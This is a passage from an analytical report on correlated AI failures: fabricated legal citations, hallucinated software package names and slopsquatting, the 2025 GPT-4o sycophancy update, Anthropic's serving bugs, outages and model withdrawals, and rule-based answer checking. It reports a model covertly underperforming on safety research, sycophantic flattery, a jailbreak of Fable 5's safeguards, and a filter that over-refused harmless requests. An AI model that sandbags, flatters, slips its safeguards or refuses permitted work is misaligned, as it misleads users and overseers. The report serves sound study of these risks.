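Other courts have made similar mistakes. Willison describes a trial judge's 2025 order that relied on fake cases before an appeals court intervened. A federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an unrelated opinion on the same day as Wingate because it misstated case outcomes and contained fake quotations, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

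Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. The printing rule would have exposed *Cousins*, because staff would have found no such decision to print. It would expose a misleading account of a real decision only if someone read the printout.

### Invented cases and misread cases

Pfefferkorn explains that Charlotin's categories include fabricated cases, false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of real cases, and reliance on outdated law. A program can catch some of these errors more easily than others.

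To find invented cases, a program extracts the name and reference from each citation and searches a database for a match. If it finds none, the case may be invented, the reference may contain a mistake, or the database may be incomplete. A person then has to find out which. In one insurance dispute recorded by Charlotin, the company corrected two citations by giving the right references to the cases.

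A program can catch a false quotation by searching the decision for the quoted words. In a trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Looking up each citation could have caught the 13 fake ones, or 62% of the 21 errors, and a text search could have caught the other eight. But these checks may catch a smaller share of errors overall, since opponents are more likely to notice errors that are easy to verify.

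Neither program can check whether a real decision supports the argument a lawyer cites it for. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that some quotations in a filing did not exist, then deleted the quotation marks but kept the false description of what the courts had decided. The revised filing would pass both checks and still mislead the court.

Someone has to read the cases to find such errors. In May 2026 a federal judge, Stacey Neumann, examined the sources cited in a filing and in the lawyer's list of corrections. Folsom reports that several cases did not support the claims attached to them and that Neumann could not find some of the quoted language. A new state court rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires verification that authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A database can show whether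 an authority exists, but checking that it is accurately cited often requires legal judgement.

Legal research companies have tried to prevent both kinds of error by having the model retrieve real documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such products in *Hallucination-Free?* (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025), asking each one more than 200 legal questions and assessing the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so an answer could count as one even if every case it cited was real.

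Hacker and colleagues give hallucination rates of 17% for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and 33% for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. The rate for Ask Practical Law AI also fell within this range. These figures describe older versions and are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The UNC Law Library cites a 2026 appeals court decision, *United States v. Farris*, as a more recent example of the problem, but an error rate can't be calculated from a single case.

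Retrieval makes it easier for a model to cite a real case, but the model can still misread the case. If better tools mainly eliminate invented cases, Charlotin's count could fall faster than the number of misleading filings, and the remaining errors will be harder for opponents to notice. AEI quotes a similar concern about false statements of law attributed to real cases.

### Whether the problem is systemic

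Invented citations are widespread and share a cause, since many people use chatbots that guess when they lack an answer. But the errors occur in unrelated disputes. According to Macintosh Zheng, fictitious citations have appeared in 42 Canadian courts and tribunals. A false citation in one court does not make another court's decision wrong unless the second court relies on it.

Courts also have a safeguard that many institutions lack, an opposing side that benefits from exposing mistakes. If opponents miss a false citation, the judge or an appeals court may still find it. Checking citations takes time, and judges complain that it distracts them from the merits of cases. The lost time adds up, but it is different from a failure that stops many courts at once.

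Individual harm can be severe and hard to undo. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, and the judge decided that the client must lose the case as a result, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). This harm to one company is grave, but it does not meet the criteria for systemic risk that Hacker and colleagues propose. On the evidence so far, such failures are frequent but mostly separate.

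That verdict depends on the checks remaining independent. Suppose the opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk each miss 20% of false citations. If they miss them independently, 4% get past both. If they rely on the same software and miss the same citations, 20% get through. According to Wingate's letter, the vendor of the chambers' citation checker had already built AI into it, though clerks also verify its results.

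The safeguard is also weaker when neither side can check the other's filings properly. People representing themselves may lack the skill or access to do so, and a busy judge may sign an order drafted by one side. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, Amir (2026) reports a case in which both sides had used AI to argue. If they used similar models, each side might accept the other's mistake.

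The risk would be more serious if an appeals court relied on an invented case, because its ruling would bind lower courts. Lawyers would then cite the appeals court's ruling, which is real, so a database lookup would find nothing wrong. Each later decision that relied on the ruling would make the false rule look better established, and correcting it would mean reopening a line of cases. Wingate's order did not have this effect, partly because a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

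Legal databases could also spread invented citations. They publish decisions that mention invented cases, often to condemn their use, and an AI research tool could retrieve a case's name without the court's warning that it is fake. If many lawyers and judges used that tool, they could all receive the same false authority, and checking the citation with the tool would appear to confirm that the case exists.

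## Invented software packages

When a language model names a software package that does not exist, anyone can then publish something under that name, whereas nobody can go back and create a 1974 court decision that a chatbot invented.

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They add packages, which are bundles of ready-made code for tasks such as reading a PDF or drawing a chart. Public registries store packages and deliver them by name. PyPI, the registry for the programming language Python, has about 857,000 names, and npm, the one for JavaScript, has about 4.2 million. When a developer enters a command with a package's name, the installer fetches whatever the registry holds under that name, and the code can then run on the developer's computer. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks,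 the Threat Remains* (2026).

A coding model generates package names the way it generates any other text, and it can look them up only if it has a tool for that. Many package names follow conventions, so a wrong name can look normal. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes an invented package called react-codeshift, apparently a blend of two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Conventions may also explain why such errors recur, because they can make one wrong name much more likely than all the others.

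### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, ran the first large test of how often models invent software packages. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow, along with tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 of those cases (19.7%) the package did not exist, and the invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. Invented packages averaged 5.2% of those named by the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% of those named by the open models.

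Those models came out in 2023 and 2024. The overall figure is still cited as a fact about current AI, for example in Churchill's *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (2026), but 13 of the 16 were open models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones. Small open models remain much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small.

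The best models seem to have improved little on this measure since 2024, but the comparison is rough. Spracklen and colleagues got most of the package names by asking each model which packages its code needed, while Churilov took them from the code and the install commands. The newer models may also have seen the old prompts in training, which would make them look better. All five newer models are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

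Churilov tested models on their own. Coding agents might do better because they can search the web and install software themselves. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent set-ups, though on "skills" rather than packages. A skill is a file of instructions for doing a task, which agents can download from public registries much as developers download packages. On average, 36.9% of the distinct skill names the agents recommended did not exist.

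That rate overstates how often a user would see an invented name, because it counts each name once, however often an agent recommends it, and the agents often recommended nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave no name for 90.9% of the 15,000 prompts, and invented 81 of the 234 distinct names it gave.

Web search did not solve the problem. A search for an invented name such as "text-editor-tool" returns many results about real text editors, but they do not show whether anyone has published a skill under that name.

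### How one user's error becomes everyone's

If a package does not exist, the installer reports an error and the developer loses a few minutes. But if someone has published harmful code under the invented name, a developer who gets that name from a model can install the code without seeing an error. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the usual word for this attack, "slopsquatting", to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

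Whether this threatens one developer or many depends on repetition. Suppose N developers ask a model for similar code and install what it names. Let e be the share who get an invented name, and m the share of those who get the most common one. A harmful package published under that name reaches

N × e × m

developers. With N = 10,000 and e = 5%, 500 developers get an invented name. If all 500 names are different, one harmful package reaches one person. If 40% of them are the same, it reaches 200. The error rate is 5% in both cases.

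A lower error rate may therefore not reduce the shared exposure. If e fell from 20% to 5% while m rose from 10% to 40%, the number of errors would fall by three quarters, but one harmful package would still reach 200 people.

The errors do not have to happen at the same time either. A model can give the same invented package name to people months apart, and one package published under that name can reach all of them. That includes people who got the name before the package was published, if they saved it in instructions that an agent still follows.

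Spracklen and colleagues tested how often four of their models repeated invented names. They took 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, was similarly persistent in the skills test. When it invented a skill for a prompt, its most frequent invention appeared in an average of 7.8 of ten runs, compared with only 1.5 to 2 for open models.

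These tests repeated prompts word for word, whereas real developers phrase their questions differently. In Yuan and colleagues' repeat test, the 500 most common invented names made up 57% of all invented recommendations. A few names were bound to make up a large share because the researchers asked the same 500 questions repeatedly. That share would probably be lower with real users, whose questions vary more.

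### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 test, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. This suggests that using models from several companies would limit exposure to any one invented name, but the figure counts a name that appears once the same as one that appears constantly.

In Churilov's data, the invented package names that recur most are largely the ones that models share. The five models invented 2,282 distinct names, 104 of which appeared in the output of all five. Those 104 names, under 5% of the total, account for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times the models named a nonexistent package. Each model answered each prompt only once, so this repetition comes from different prompts and different models.

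Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of package names that both invented by the number that at least one invented. The overlap averaged 0.22 and was highest, at 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Nobody has established the cause, as with the shared wrong answers on benchmarks. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often refer to packages by informal names, or that they extend the same naming conventions too far.

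A user could accept a package only if two models recommend it independently. This would remove most one-off inventions, but it would let through names that both models invent, and those names could expose the most people.

(Yuan and colleagues also measured overlap, but their counts conflict. They report 5,669 distinct invented skill names, all but 410 of them from a single set-up, yet the numbers in their results table add up to about 18,300, far more than that would allow.)

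### Known incidents

The best-documented case, which harmed nobody, involved react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. In October 2025 someone added 47 AI-written skills to a public collection, and at least two of them included instructions for agents to run the package. By January 2026 the instructions had spread to 237 code repositories, nearly all of them copies of the original collection. Eriksen, a security researcher, then registered the name with an empty package so that nobody else could take it. After an initial burst of downloads by automated scanners, the package continued to get one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

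In this case the repetition came from people copying a file, so a name that a model invents only once can still be repeated if its output spreads.

Other incidents are harder to interpret:

- **A near miss.** An engineer at the software firm Softjourn almost installed a malicious package under a name that a coding agent had invented, according to Churchill. The firm requires staff to check every package an AI recommends, and the engineer noticed that this one was a few days old and had almost no downloads.
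- **A lookalike.** DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes unused-imports, a malicious npm package with a name close to that of a real one. It still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026, after npm had put it on hold. AI tools may have been recommending it, but old project files could also explain the downloads.
- **A campaign.** Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* says the attackers behind PhantomRaven chose package names to exploit hallucinations. This is evidence of what they intended, and does not show how many victims got the names from a model.

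Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that, in a July 2026 demonstration, researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. None of these accounts includes a compromise of many organisations traced to a single invented name.

Roughly six months later, Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%) had been registered. At least one of the new packages contained malware, and at least one was a harmless reservation. Churilov did not inspect most of the others.

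Churilov mistakenly left the list of names shared by all five models on a public website for six months, but people registered those names no more often than the unpublished ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the study could have detected only a large increase, from 1% to about 10%, and few people may have seen the list.

### Checking whether a package exists

The obvious remedy is a simple hybrid in which a rule looks up every package name in the registry and rejects those it cannot find. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies a rule while the model is still writing, to try to eliminate invented names altogether.

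An existence check saves time but adds little security, because the installer already fails when a package is missing. The error becomes dangerous once someone has registered the invented name, and the check then approves the package. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues consider this kind of filter ineffective as a defence.

The check can also approve the wrong package even without an attack. A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDFs may suggest "tabula", as Schipper explains in *Slopsquatting* (2026). That package exists, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012; the right one is tabula-py. Schipper also looked up four package names that a recent paper had given as examples of names invented by AI, and found all four on PyPI.

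It can also reject correct code, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it. For example, programmers install opencv-python but import it as cv2. Churilov's first list of shared inventions had 121 Python names, and 26 of them turned out to be correct references of this kind.

In this report's terms, the rule has poor coverage because it checks only whether a name exists, while the harm depends on who published the package and what it does. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a checker that also examines a package's metadata, the information that describes it. The Softjourn engineer judged the package similarly, by its age and downloads. Such signs are useful but not proof, since every legitimate package was once new and had few downloads.

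Relying on the registry could make a model worse. Churilov describes a training method that reduces invented names by using the registry to label each name valid or invalid. If someone has already registered an invented name, the method labels it valid and teaches the model to keep recommending it.

### What an approved list costs

A stricter rule allows only packages that someone has reviewed. An invented name then stays blocked even after an attacker registers it, unless a reviewer approves it by mistake. This addresses the shared exposure because the name stays blocked however many models suggest it.

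Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists a blunt and reactive approach that needs constant verification and updating. The amount of reviewing depends on how often developers need a new package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of the code changes proposed by agents added one. The figure for Python was 2.8%.

Those additions were very diverse, however. Agents added 1,119 different packages a total of 2,128 times, so each was added fewer than two times on average. A short list of approved packages would block many legitimate requests, and a long one would take a lot of work to maintain. A large company can probably afford a reviewer for every new package, but a lone developer can't and may be tempted to approve whatever the agent requests.

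Companies could share the work by subscribing to the same list, but if the list's reviewers approved a harmful package, every subscriber's rule would let it through.

Giving the model a list of real names before it answers has a different drawback, because the model often picks a real name that isn't the one the user needs. Yuan and colleagues found that this method cut the average share of invented skills from 40.8% to 3.2% in four open models, but even the best-defended system named the right skill only about one time in six.

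Registries can also block a name. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm replaces some malicious packages with placeholders that nobody else can take over. Eriksen's empty package had the same effect for react-codeshift. Because all developers depend on the same registry, one reservation protects users of every model, including those who check nothing. It would be easy to reserve the 104 names that all five models invented, but not the hundreds of thousands that models have invented only occasionally. A registry also can't reserve a name until somebody has noticed it.

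## When one provider's model changes or disappears

An AI company's customers depend on the same model, much as developers depend on a package registry, so a single mistake by the company can affect all of them. The model may start giving worse answers or stop answering. Customers notice an outage at once, but they may act on bad answers for weeks before anyone finds the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

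In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and it ran on GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

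OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains and tests updates. The programmer Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and later compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

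In the last stage of training, the model writes answers and a program scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

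Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings carry 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.72 to 0.58. Now suppose two changes each add 10 percentage points to that weight. The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, at 0.68 to 0.62, but after both changes the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64.

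The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

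Those signals were a poor check for flattery because they had much the same weakness as the training. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their ratings encourages flattery, and a trial that asks whether they like the resulting model will approve it.

OpenAI had tests for hallucination, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. An update that made the model invent more facts could therefore also have reached the public. Afterwards, the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch.

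By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, users had little information about what had changed. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it had explained too little about them in its release notes.

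OpenAI's engineers knew every change in the update, but in these accounts the company never established which ones caused the flattery or how much each contributed. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, could have shown how much each one mattered, but OpenAI reported no such experiment. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that another model, GPT-6 Astra, had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company had not found the exact cause.

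The lack of an explanation did not delay the withdrawal, because engineers can restore an old version without knowing what is wrong with the new one. It matters more for the next update, because a company that does not know which change caused the harm cannot be sure of leaving it out.

Of the cases so far, this one shows most clearly how one fault can reach a huge number of people at once, because the same update shifted everyone's answers in the same direction within two days. The extent of the harm is much less clear. OpenAI did not estimate how many people acted on bad advice. It described a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which does not show whether businesses paying to use the model in their own software also received the flattering version.

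### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Effect | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for very long texts | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September |
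| Wrong server settings | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A bug in the software that translates code for Google's TPU chips | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change between 4 and 12 September |

The third fault shows how a model can give a wrong answer even when its training is sound. Before the program draws a token, it discards the very improbable ones. The models are too large for one chip, so the program must compare probabilities held on many chips. Some of these calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and the program could drop the most probable token from the comparison.

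Engineers had found a version of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. If it omits "Au" after "The chemical symbol for gold is", the program has to choose another token, however high a probability the model gave "Au".

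The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic did not start investigating until late August, although complaints had begun early that month. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared, the company reported on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints looked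 like random variation.

The first fault had affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which raised the share to 16% in the worst hour two days later. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but the company did not immediately connect the two.

Even a low error rate can affect many people. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 50 requests would have a one in three chance of being misrouted at least once. About 30% of Claude Code users were. The system usually sent a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

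This may help explain why OpenAI recognised its problem within days and Anthropic took weeks. ChatGPT's users had all received the same update, so their complaints agreed, whereas Claude's users contradicted one another. A fault may be easier to detect when it affects every user than when it affects only some. But two incidents are weak evidence, and flattery is conspicuous. Users might have taken much longer to notice an update that slightly increased the number of invented facts for everyone.

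Anthropic ended up with the better explanation because much of the trouble was in ordinary code and settings, which engineers can read and test piece by piece. The model still made the problem harder to diagnose, because its answers normally vary and include some mistakes, so errors caused by a defect in the code or settings can go unnoticed.

Exposure to the faults also depended on which company delivered the model. Customers can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither service had the other two faults. A clinic that knew its software used Sonnet 4 could not have worked out its exposure without also knowing which service the vendor used.

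### An outage that several AI services shared

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT, Claude, the social network X, online games and some of New Jersey Transit's digital services. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. A change to the permissions on one of its databases had doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that handled traffic, causing it to crash. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and the rest of the service recovered later that day.

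People could not reach the language models, much as they could not reach X, but the models themselves had not failed. The outage is still relevant to the argument about single points of failure because it shows that two competing AI companies can depend on the same supplier. Someone who used ChatGPT and kept Claude's website as a backup could have lost both at once.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

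Customers can also lose access to a model that works well. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for use in cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

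The dispute was about misuse. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to the big cloud services soon after.

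The research firm Gartner considered the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few organisations could have built much on it in that time. All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that thousands of vendors had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

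There is no good public evidence of what customers did during those weeks. Some may have used an older Claude model, moved to another company or just waited. Good evidence is also missing for the people who lost ChatGPT and Claude in the Cloudflare outage. So we can say that many people lost access at the same time, but not how much work stopped or whether anyone came to harm.

Fable 5 was also a somewhat different service when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before.

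Customers can do little to predict the next such order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that by October the Trump administration had not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear even which models the framework covers.

### Who depends on which model

When a model changes or disappears, someone has to work out which services are affected. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, an alert by the law firm Greenberg Traurig about the June order, warns that access to a restricted model may be embedded in internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts or data to it. A company would have to find all of these before it could obey an export order. It would need the same list to learn whether a faulty update had affected its work.

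Even if every company kept such a list, no one would automatically have them all. Suppose a provider sells to 1,000 software vendors, each of which serves 200 clinics. The provider knows its 1,000 customers and each vendor knows its own 200, but no one has a list of all 200,000 clinics. During the faults of August 2025, Anthropic could calculate the share of requests that went to the wrong servers. That share does not measure how many of the answers ended up in a medical record or loan decision.

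Public information could fill part of the gap, but developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could make public. The average score was 41, and the companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 36.

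The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

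Several indicators directly concern dependence. To satisfy them, a company must disclose the five outside products and the five businesses that use a model most, and the five largest government contracts. These disclosures would help a regulator see whether, for example, two large banks rely on the same model. But a company could score full marks and still leave most of the dependence hidden. The disclosures would not help much with the clinics, because a small vendor of medical software would never appear among the top five.

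Another indicator measures whether a developer discloses which models its own model derives from. Such disclosure would be a first step towards explaining pairs like the near-identical Google and Writer models. Stanford CRFM found that six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero on the group of indicators that includes this one.

### When switching providers helps

An outage is the easiest of these failures to guard against. Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, a customer who can switch between them loses service for about one hour a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a network company that both use, the customer loses about 18 hours, nearly all because of that company. That is still much less than 88, and the customer could reduce it further by choosing providers with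 less in common.

These figures apply only if the backup provider has enough spare capacity. If a large provider fails and most of its customers switch to the same rival, that rival may slow down or turn customers away.

A backup model helps with wrong answers only if somebody notices the error. Switching would probably have helped a ChatGPT user who recognised the flattery in April 2025, because one company's update caused it, but not a user who believed the praise. And when models share an error, as they often did in Kim and colleagues' exam data, the backup may repeat it.

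Automatic switching can also turn a missing answer into a wrong one. Many vendors could program their software to call a second model whenever the first fails to respond. The service then stays up, but it runs on a model that the vendor may have tested less thoroughly, with instructions written for the first. Doctors who do not know about the switch have no reason to check the day's notes more carefully. For some tasks, it would be safer for the software to stop and leave the work to people, if they still have the time and skill to do it.

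## Checking chatbot answers against written rules

A backup model cannot help when nobody notices that an answer is wrong. Engineers build hybrid architectures partly to catch such answers automatically. For example, a company can translate its written rules into formal logic and have a solver check each chatbot answer against them before a customer reads it.

### The case for hybrids

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that making language models larger will not overcome their basic limits. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) write that large models still have problems reasoning reliably, and that hybrids are the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially where people need to understand and trust the result. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that a company's commercial potential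 is limited if it can't eliminate hallucinations, and he cited AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a successful hybrid.

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist in London, similarly argues that trustworthy AI needs both neural networks, which learn well from data, and logic, which lets people follow each step of an argument. He helped develop Logic Tensor Networks, which build logical rules into a neural network. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, note that methods of this type require changes to a model's design or training, which makes them hard to apply to a language model that is already trained. The two systems in this section leave the model unchanged and check its input or output text.

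Other researchers think hybrids are a step backwards. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, is known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to beat systems built on human knowledge. He said in an article carried by Scientific American that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is therefore "probably a mistake". The same article quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how such networks learn.

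This dispute is mostly about how to build more capable AI. A shop can use a solver to check its chatbot's statements about refunds whichever side is right. Sutton's objection is still relevant to the work involved, because somebody has to check and maintain the rules. Neither side addresses whether systems in different institutions fail together.

### Turning a refund policy into rules

Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives more detailed results.

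Suppose an online shop has this policy: "We refund any item returned within 30 days of delivery. After that, we refund only faulty items." The shop uploads the document, and a language model translates it into variables and rules. The variables could be daysSinceDelivery (a whole number), isFaulty (true or false) and refundDue (true or false). The rules would then be:

1. If daysSinceDelivery is at most 30, then refundDue.
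2. If isFaulty, then refundDue.
3. If daysSinceDelivery is over 30 and the item is not faulty, then not refundDue.

The service stores rules in a standard logic language, where the first rule is `(=> (<= daysSinceDelivery 30) refundDue)`. Staff can read the rules in structured English, correct them, and test them with sample questions and answers. Checking three rules this way is easy, but when An and colleagues had the system translate a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, which few people could check by reading.

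When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into premises (the customer's situation) and claims (what the answer asserts). The solver then tests whether each claim can be true alongside the rules and premises, and whether its opposite can.

| Can the claim be true? | Can the claim be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid |
| No | Yes | Invalid |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable: the answer depends on something unstated |
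| No | No | Impossible: the premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |

Three other results cover text that is too complex, translations that disagree, and text that does not fit the shop's variables.

### Three wrong answers

**An error the solver catches.** A customer writes that a lamp arrived 45 days ago and works, but doesn't suit the room. The chatbot promises a refund. The premises are daysSinceDelivery = 45 and isFaulty = false, and the claim is refundDue = true. Rule 3 makes that claim impossible, so the result is Invalid, and the service names the rule. If the customer had not said whether the lamp worked, the result would be Satisfiable, and the chatbot could ask whether it did.

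The shop's software, not the service, has to decide whether to show the answer, ask the customer a question, or send the violated rule back to the chatbot for a rewrite. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates such a correction with an invented airline. A chatbot answers that a passenger can correct a misspelled surname at the airport. The check returns Invalid, with a suggestion that the passenger would have to make the request by email.

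**An error in translation.** Another customer says a working lamp arrived six weeks ago, and the chatbot again promises a refund. This time the translating model records daysSinceDelivery as 6 instead of 42. With that value, rule 1 grants a refund, so the result is Valid. The solver applied the rules correctly, but to the wrong number of days.

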